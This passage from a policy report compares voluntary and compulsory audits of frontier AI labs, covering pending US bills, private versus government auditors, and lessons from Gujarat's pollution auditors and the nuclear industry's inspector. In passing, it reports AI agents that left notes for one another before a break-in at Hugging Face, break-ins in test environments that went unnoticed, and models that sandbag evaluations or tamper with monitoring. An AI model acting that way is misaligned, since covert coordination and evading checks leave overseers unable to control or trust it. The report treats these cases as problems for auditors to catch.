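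The episode supports compulsory disclosure more clearly than compulsory audits. Anthropic had missed the break-ins, so an auditor who only read its reports would have missed them too. An auditor who searched the logs of test environments might have caught them, but only if the audit covered those logs. A developer that negotiates its own audit could easily leave the logs out in good faith, because it sees no reason to look there.

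### How companies have kept earlier promises

The White House commitments of 2023 offer a way to check whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies, the original seven and nine that joined later, using a detailed rubric for the eight commitments. Companies received credit only for behaviour they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

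A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have legitimate reasons not to publicize how they guard their weights. Several of the 16 companies also don't build frontier models. The scores are therefore a better measure of how much outsiders could verify than of how safely the companies behaved. Supporters of mandates consider this nearly as bad as unsafe behavior, because the public can't place much trust in a promise that nobody can check.

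A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as a release. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks and how outsiders, including governments, take part in the testing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025. About three weeks later it published a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, but the first version contained little detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its promise.

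Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. It later said that it was honouring the Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined its models. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, writes that campaigners worry about a novel way of releasing models. Google may be sincere, but if a company can call a model experimental while the public uses it, the company decides when its promises begin to apply.

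A law would have to settle the same question, and the leading bill in Congress may not. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". This sensibly exempts a developer that lends a model to an auditor. But a company might also claim that a public "experimental" release was mainly for evaluation, and a regulator or a court would then have to decide.

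### Britain's access to new models

Britain's record is longer, because its institute has depended on developers' goodwill since 2023. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading companies agreed in principle that governments should help test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading labs had still not given the British institute access for pre-release testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected that companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

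These explanations proved partly right. Two months later Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and British and American testers published joint evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models by the end of the year. The companies were late rather than unwilling, but they released several major models in the meantime, and the British government could do nothing about it.

The September 2026 dispute over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, is harder to interpret. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI but had given similar American bodies access. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

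This looked like a lab withdrawing from an audit, but two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be held back until American officials had examined them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but it had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

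The policy had changed by 12 October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Nothing in this episode suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, and American testers had the model. The episode supports the narrower point that access that depends on permission can end for reasons unrelated to safety. A British law might not have preserved that access. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. And if the US government had forbidden the company to share the model while British law required it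 to, the company would have had to break one country's law or stay out of the British market.

Supporters of mandates most fear that a lab will learn of a dangerous result, stop cooperating with its testers and release the model. None of these cases shows that happening, but the public would probably not hear of it under the present rules, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. The record does show companies delaying, disclosing little, and deciding for themselves what their promises cover.

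### What the FRONTIER Act would compel

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would require audits, but private organisations would conduct them. Government staff would license some of the auditors and act on their warnings.

The bill covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places more duties on larger companies. All covered companies must publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks by the time they deploy it, and must report critical safety incidents. A developer is "large" if over the previous 36 months it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A large developer must also publish a plan for managing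 catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and hire a third party each year to check that it has done so. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control. The plan must also cover models that the company uses only in-house.

An annual audit of this kind checks whether a company kept to its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. To address this, the bill would have federal rules set minimum contents for the plans. It would also require a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the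 verifier could see unredacted records at any time.

A model is "good enough" here if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If officials thought a model would bring benefits worth $500 billion, it could pass this test with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. Many people would call that risk unacceptable, particularly if those who stood to benefit and those who stood to be harmed were different people.

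The verifiers would have reasons to be strict. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license them only after approving their methods and their independence from the industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a proper fix that the developer failed to make. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, so a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the verifiers are staying independent.

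A verifier that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the final order at a hearing. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

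Under these provisions, a company could not leave the scheme without breaking the law, an approved method would replace a negotiated scope, and someone would have the power to stop a release. But the bill does not require a verifier's approval before release, so a company that disagreed with its verifier could go ahead unless the danger was grave enough for an emergency order. The developer would still decide whether to release after a wide range of bad results that fell short of that threshold.

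The bill would also remove some existing duties. It bars states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, and Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The federal bill gives large developers a year from enactment to hire an auditor, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, the first federal audits would begin in about June 2028, the same year as Illinois's. The country would gain a wider law with stronger penalties, but it would not get compulsory audits much sooner.

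OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, sought to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in.

### The other bills

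The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft also relied on licensed private verifiers but put CAISI's director in charge of them. The verifiers would audit large developers twice a year and whenever the director asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The director's power to order audits would have brought the scheme closer to a government-led one. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) explains that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, broadly welcomed the draft but told reporters that its "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

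Senators have gone further, proposing that the government itself test models. In July Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the Secure AI Development Act. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) describes it as mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. At least 21 days before releasing a model, developers would have to give the NSA its weights and details of how it runs, according to *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (PolicyRisk, 2026). An older bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour.

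| Proposal | Who would examine the developer | When | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors; licensed verifiers for the very largest | Yearly; continuously for the very largest | Sent to two House committees, July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed verifiers under CAISI | Twice a year and on request | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA | At least 21 days before release | Introduced in the Senate, July 2026 |
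| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025 |

A mandate compels little if the fine for breaking it is small. A company with $10 billion a year in revenue takes in about $27 million a day. Warner's bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, which is less than 0.4% of that. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the minimum in Hawley's bill at $1 million a day, or nearly 4%. The FRONTIER Act's fine for defying an emergency order could reach $10 million, more than a third of a day's revenue. At Warner's minimum, a company in a close race might pay the fine and skip the test. But Warner's bill allows higher fines, and public anger might cost the company more than the fine.

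Warner also tried a faster route on 29 September, when he sought the Senate's unanimous consent for a mandatory-review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Any one senator can block such a request, so the objection doesn't indicate how a normal vote would have gone. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to try again.

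A separate group of senators had been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

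The November elections mainly changed these bills' prospects in the next Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be introduced again. Democrats will then control both houses and choose which bills get a vote. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. President Trump could veto a bill, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. The FRONTIER Act may have the best chance, because it has Republican sponsors and the support of a leading developer, and it relies on private auditors instead of government ones.

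### Expertise first, or law first?

Defenders of voluntary testing reply that a mandate needs people who know how to test frontier models, and that voluntary testing trained them. This is largely right. CAISI and UK AISI learned to test on models that developers chose to share. Freedman and Hadfield, who argue for a mandate, say private groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already have much of the expertise it would require, but these groups also learned partly through access that the labs gave them. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests.

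The reply explains why testing began as voluntary, and why that was a good way to begin, but not why it should remain so. After three years, the testers have methods and a track record, but they lack staff and money, which companies' permission does not provide. A legal duty to undergo audits might, because it would give Congress a reason to fund the work and would bring private auditors customers. But if a law suddenly required audits of every large developer, the few experienced testers could not do them all, and less competent firms might fill the gap.

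Another reply is that Congress could write poor tests into law. AI changes quickly, so a set of biology questions required by statute could soon measure nothing useful, while companies kept passing the test and citing the result. The FRONTIER Act avoids the crudest version of this mistake. It names no tests, requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum rules for safety plans every year, and would revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete.

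But its threshold is a real example of the problem. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Suppose a dangerous model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today, and better methods then cut that to a tenth. An equally dangerous model would need 3 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring it back in. The parties to a voluntary agreement can change its triggers as soon as they both agree. Letting the regulator move the threshold in both directions would mostly fix this defect, so the defect is a better argument for amending the bill than for having no bill.

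Supporters of mandates reply that demanding standards help create the science they depend on. If a company cannot release a model until it has shown that the model is safe, it has a strong reason to pay for better ways of showing it. This is plausible, but it requires a regulator willing to refuse approval while the tests are still uncertain. A regulator might approve everything out of nervousness or block useful models for years out of caution.

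Some people want an alternative to both voluntary access and legal compulsion. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) agrees with the critics that accountability requires standards, openness and independent evaluation as well as letting officials look at a model. The organisation, which runs self-regulation schemes for American businesses, would have an independent industry body provide these. Such a body could move faster than Congress, but it would still struggle with a large developer that chose not to join.

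The remaining charge is that voluntary schemes make lawmakers complacent. Some supporters of these schemes do hope to prevent a law. Ball and Frazier recommend voluntary testing partly for that reason, and Hersey sees the companies' eagerness to work with testing bodies as part of an effort to avoid strict rules. The events of 2026 give the charge only modest support. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord and Cruz blocked Warner's bill, but Everett and Gold had reported that morning that the wider Senate talks had already stalled, before the signing could have had much effect.

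Voluntary review also seems to have provoked some lawmakers. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators demanded answers about the administration's unpredictable oversight and its opaque standards for judging models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Illinois enacted its audit law the month after Trump signed the executive order. In September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

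Voluntary testing is most likely to displace a law when it produces reassuring headlines but no record of which labs didn't take part. CAISI could reduce that danger without any new powers by publishing a list of which frontier models it had and had not tested before release. Companies might object, and some could threaten to stop cooperating. But lawmakers could then see which labs had refused testing and whether those labs had the most worrying models.

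## The case against government as the auditor

The leading House bills would leave audits to private organisations licensed by the government. Supporters of that design want outsiders to check frontier developers but think government employees are the wrong people to do it. Other critics fear that any routine government review, however mild at first, will turn into a requirement that developers get permission to release a model.

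### Private auditors with a government licence

Dean Ball, who with Frazier had proposed voluntary testing by CAISI, argued for private auditors in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June 2026. The essay discloses that he was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies the auditors would examine. He was also affiliated with Fathom, which promotes private verifiers. He presents the proposal as his own.

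*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already made a longer version of the argument in January. It proposes that private organisations do most of the auditing while governments set minimum standards, approve the auditors and punish careless ones. The paper has dozens of authors, who do not all endorse every claim. Ball is one of them, so the paper is not independent support for his view. Others work for Fathom, or for METR and Apollo Research, which already test models and would probably carry out some of the audits.

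Ball's main worry is staffing. Auditors have to understand systems that some of the world's best-paid engineers built a few months earlier, and he doubts that people with that skill will work for a government salary. Auditors would also need a lot of computing power at short notice, and he points out that the law often forbids agencies to move that quickly or flexibly. He also expects auditors to invent new methods, such as continuous audits in which AI does much of the checking, and thinks private groups are more likely to do so.

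The staffing figures so far give this argument little support. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 employees at the end of 2025 and Apollo Research 15 to 20. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Private auditors also compete with the labs for staff, and a non-profit probably cannot match the labs' pay either. Congress could also loosen the federal pay rules, since it already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the banking regulators pay more than the ordinary federal scale. Ball's argument is stronger as a judgement about Washington in mid-2026, when CAISI was struggling to keep a director.

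He also hopes that foreign governments would trust a private auditor more than an arm of the US government, whose policies change with each president. An American lab could then show the same audit to many countries. European rules leave some room for this. Brundage and colleagues note that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, if they can find qualified ones. But the European Commission can still test a model itself, and Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. European officials might also doubt the independence of an auditor that could lose its American licence by displeasing Washington.

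Under Ball's plan, a federal agency or a council of appointed officials would review applications from auditors and license those it trusted. One auditor might specialise in cyber risks, another in biology, and another in how labs manage AI that helps build its own successors. The government could require the largest labs to be certified, or it could encourage certification by protecting certified labs from some lawsuits or buying only from them. Ball expects market pressure too, because large companies would avoid an uncertified lab and insurers might refuse to cover it. California's legislature passed a similar scheme, SB 813, in August 2026. Stan reports that the bill would require a state agency to certify private verifiers by January 2028.

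Ball acknowledges the obvious weakness that these auditors would at first check only whether a lab follows its own safety plan. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent plan, and that the labs are best placed to write good ones. Auditors who work inside several labs would gradually learn which practices are best, and they or a government agency could eventually write common standards. He is probably right that the labs have the most relevant knowledge today. But until common standards exist, customers might not notice if a certified lab's plan is undemanding.

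### Auditing the company instead of the model

Ball wants auditors to examine the whole lab and pay less attention to individual models. Labs produce many models, legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics soon become outdated, and some dangers arise when labs use models internally. Future models may also keep learning after release, with weights that change daily or differ between users. It would then be unclear which model a certificate covered.

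Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate test of one model can mislead people about the company. The lab may have tested its best-behaved product while a riskier version with fewer safeguards runs inside the company or at a customer's data centre. A lab may also defend its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copies them can bypass the product's safeguards.

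These arguments support company audits, but a public body could carry those out too. The most persuasive argument for private auditors is that auditing could give the government too much power. To audit a company properly, auditors would need to read internal messages, interview staff and follow decisions as managers make them, possibly for years. A government team with that access could also learn about the company's customers, its lawsuits and its dealings with the governing party's opponents. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they don't want one institution to hold so much power over AI. A private auditor could misuse the same information, but unlike the government, it could not also investigate the company, cancel its federal contracts or restrict its exports.

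### What each level of audit could find

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and can be more confident in the conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, with control over its safety filters; some internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
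| 2, moderate | Several months or more; partial access to models' internal workings; internal records and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
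| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls the cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It says that level 3 was very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time of writing, but that both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

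The government's review under Executive Order 14409 lasts at most 30 days and covers one model, so it resembles a level 1 audit in length and breadth, though testers with security clearances can look for things that private testers cannot. That review, like any level 1 audit, would probably have missed the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another before the Hugging Face break-in. A level 2 auditor might have found them by sampling the right repository. Level 3 auditors would have had the authority to search every repository, and monitoring software could have alerted them to the unusual traffic.

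The levels also complicate the case against government auditors. According to the paper, agreements between the United States and China might one day require level 4, which would probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. So even people who want mostly private auditing would involve the government when the stakes are highest. Ball also wants national security agencies to keep testing models for threats that governments understand best, but he objects to giving them the regulatory job of deciding whether a lab is well run.

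### The fear of licensing by another name

Some critics worry more about what officials will do with their access than about whether government testers are competent. When the administration told companies in August 2026 that it would not publish its review framework, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

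A lab that refuses a voluntary review may expect trouble elsewhere, because the officials who run it often work alongside others who award contracts, control exports or decide which suppliers threaten national security. If the criteria are secret, a lab that cooperates cannot prove it has done enough, and it may wait for an informal signal before releasing anything. Ball believed this had happened within weeks of Executive Order 14409, citing the government's suspension of public access to Anthropic's Fable model and limits on who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6. He predicted that officials with no standard to apply would refuse every lab that asked to release a powerful model.

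The economic case against long reviews is that, as Ball explains, labs recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. He adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve only the hundred companies the government approves. This case doesn't depend on David Sacks's reported objections to a 90-day review, which come from a consultant's account.

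Some people who distrust state review still accept auditors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the White House Accord "in many ways a positive step" because it points towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The objection is strongest against secret and open-ended reviews. An agency could answer much of it by publishing its criteria, keeping to a deadline and giving written reasons that a lab could challenge. Secrecy can also leave the government with fewer volunteers. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the August briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the review.

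Licensed private auditors would reduce the government's power over labs but not remove it. An official who wanted to punish a lab could threaten to revoke the licence of the auditor that had approved it. A licensing law would therefore need protections, such as limited grounds for revoking a licence, a right of appeal and enough auditors that no lab depends on a single one.

### How nine other industries divide the work

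In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper from a 2024 conference on AI ethics, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues approached the question by comparing nine existing audit regimes, most of them American. These included aircraft certification, medical software approval, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio device authorisation, and audits of public companies' annual reports.

For each case, the researchers estimated how uncertain the risks were, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how intrusive an audit had to be and how sensitive the auditor's information was. They called an audit more "critical" when these were high. The measures were rough. For example, they gauged uncertainty by the length of the relevant international standards and the number still in development, and sensitivity by government secrecy classifications. They then compared the results with how much of the auditing a public body did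 itself.

Public bodies did more of the auditing where audits were more critical and where a few large companies dominated the market, most clearly in aircraft certification and nuclear cybersecurity. Radio devices are less dangerous, easier to check and far too numerous for officials to test every one, so private laboratories do most of the testing. Private accountants also audit annual reports.

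The authors turn this pattern into a procedure with three steps:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. If the risks are serious and poorly understood, or the evidence is sensitive, the auditor needs to be independent of the company. An auditor chosen by the company will do only if people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
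3. Choose the kind of auditor that best fits both answers.

Applied to AI, the procedure splits the work. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in model evaluations that concern critical risks, need access to a model's internal workings and produce sensitive results. One example is a test of whether a model could help design a weapon, because a full account of a successful test might help an attacker. Specialists appointed by the government could take part, along with senior staff from the lab. Few companies build frontier models, so even a slow public agency might keep up with the tests.

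They would leave audits of company management, most security audits and simple black-box tests to a private market that a public body supervises. Auditors in other industries already know how to check whether a company keeps proper records or controls access to its buildings, and the results of these audits are usually less dangerous if they leak.

Stein and colleagues' position is closer to Ball's than it first appears. Both would have private auditors examine how a lab is run and government specialists test for threats that depend on secret knowledge. They disagree most about tests that need deep access but little classified information, such as looking inside a model for signs that it deliberately does badly on evaluations. Ball would probably give these tests to private experts, while Stein and colleagues would want a public body involved because the risk is serious and poorly understood.

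They also suggest a different order from the one Ball proposes. In several of their cases, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies first learned from direct access to companies, then wrote standard guidelines, and over time passed some of the auditing to private firms. Ball would begin with private auditors and let standards emerge from their work. The order matters because a licensing agency that has never tested a frontier model would struggle to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

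The study describes who does the auditing but does not measure whether the regimes prevent harm, so it cannot show which arrangement works best. It assumes that a regime suited to its industry is likely to be effective. Politics and accident also shape regimes, as the authors recognise, so the nine cases could share a pattern for reasons that have little to do with safety. The authors also concede that the severity of the risks from advanced AI is disputed, and their first step depends on how severe they are.

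Their estimate of what public auditing would require is still a useful warning. They think an American agency would need hundreds of auditing staff, many of them technical specialists. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, 200 people would cost $50 million a year, five times CAISI's budget. If Congress does not provide that money, a government auditor could be formally independent but have too few staff to find much.

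### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the frontier AI company it audits has few other potential clients in the field. Brundage and colleagues note that accountancy rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist AI auditor with six large clients could hardly stay under either limit, because even if they paid equal amounts, each would provide about 17% of its fees.

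Payment can also take the form of computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits, according to Stan, and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The investigation would have been much harder without help from the company under investigation, though this does not show that METR was biased.

The White House Accord lets each company hire its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited assurance services, so stricter rules on who can audit could bring it business, but her question also applies to her own firm.

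The best evidence on whether payment matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants had to hire a private environmental auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

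The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent technical staff then visited a random sample of plants and repeated the readings, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings were accurate earned more.

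Under the old system, implausibly many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. For particulates (fine solid particles in the smoke), auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit, while back-checks found that about 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better people.

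Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction compared with the normal differences between plants. Much of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

The experiment is encouraging for private auditing, because the auditors stayed private and still became much more truthful. It is less encouraging for the schemes now on offer to AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer choose and pay its verifier, as the Accord does with auditors, and Ball's essay does not settle who should choose or pay the verifier. Anthropic's suggestion that agencies assign top-rated evaluators at random comes closest to the Gujarat design, but includes only one part of that design. The researchers changed several things at once, so their overall result cannot show how well random assignment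 would work alone.

Copying the back-checks would be harder. An inspector can measure a chimney again and compare the two numbers. A second AI auditor can rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model, but two teams with different skills may get different answers even if both are honest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. Back-checks could still expose an auditor who skipped tests or left bad results out of a report, but the licensing agency would need its own small team of capable testers to do them.

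Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors, and only a few groups have tested frontier models in depth. Central payment looks easier. If six companies each needed a $5 million audit every year, a fund would have to raise $30 million a year, and a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could pay its share with 0.05% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, who would lose money if an audit missed a serious risk. They do not recommend one yet because there is little evidence on which works best, but they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for level 3 audits.

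### The nuclear industry's own inspector

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may be the most successful example of an industry inspecting itself. In March 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the electricity companies founded INPO that December. Every company that operated a commercial nuclear plant in the United States joined.

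About every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies' plants to conduct a peer review of each plant. They spend roughly two weeks watching operators, examining maintenance and asking how managers deal with problems. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but INPO has shared them at meetings of the companies' chief executives, where a poor result is embarrassing. A poor result also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

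This arrangement avoids much of the trouble that the Gujarat experiment exposed. The companies pay for INPO together through membership dues, and a plant cannot replace it with a more lenient inspector. They also have a reason to want strict inspections of one another, because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. Federal law added a financial reason by requiring every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any plant cost more than that plant's own insurance would cover.

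The safety record since then is good. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, and no American plant has had another accident like Three Mile Island. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979. The commission keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can fine an operator or shut a reactor down.

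INPO has sometimes needed that power behind it. For several years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner did too little in response. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and senior executives left soon afterwards. Rees uses the case to show that INPO could apply much more pressure once the commission had acted.

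Two inspectors can also miss the same thing. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of metal lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the commission's inspectors had caught the damage as it grew.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports secret, which probably encourages plant staff to speak openly. But it also means the public has to rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff can read them. In 1992, a federal appeals court held that the commission could withhold such reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

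Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some of the ways that helped INPO. A few large companies dominate it, and a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all. But most American electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could share safety methods without helping a rival take their customers. AI labs compete directly and guard their methods, and engineers reviewing a competitor's lab would see valuable secrets. INPO's inspectors also began with a technology that engineers had run for two decades, while AI auditors are still working out what good practice is. Insurance also puts less pressure on AI labs. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether.

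INPO is therefore good evidence for adding a private inspector to a public regulator, but poor evidence for replacing the regulator with one. Among the American proposals, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the nuclear arrangement, because its private verifiers would report imminent dangers to a Commerce Secretary who could suspend a model. The Accord has no such official, so if a company's board ignored its auditor's warning of a serious danger, nobody would have the power under the Accord to step in.

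## What a lab gains and loses by cooperating

While testing is voluntary, a lab will usually let the government test its models only if its managers expect the company to gain more than it loses. Whether it does depends heavily on how long testing delays a release and on what officials and courts do with the findings. The losses mostly come within weeks, while many of the gains are uncertain or go to other people.

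### Delay, staff and secrets

Delay is usually the largest cost, because a frontier model earns most before rivals catch up. Ball argues in his Hyperdimensional essay that delay also holds back safeguards, because developers improve them by watching how large numbers of people use a model, and they learn little of this before its release. He thinks Anthropic could have made the strict safeguards on its Fable model less obstructive, without reducing safety, if the public had kept access to it.

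A 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 need not delay a release by 30 days, because the developer may still be running its own tests during that time and the review may end weeks before the public release. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden suggest in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that developers consider allowing for the full 30 days and that customers prepare for delays.

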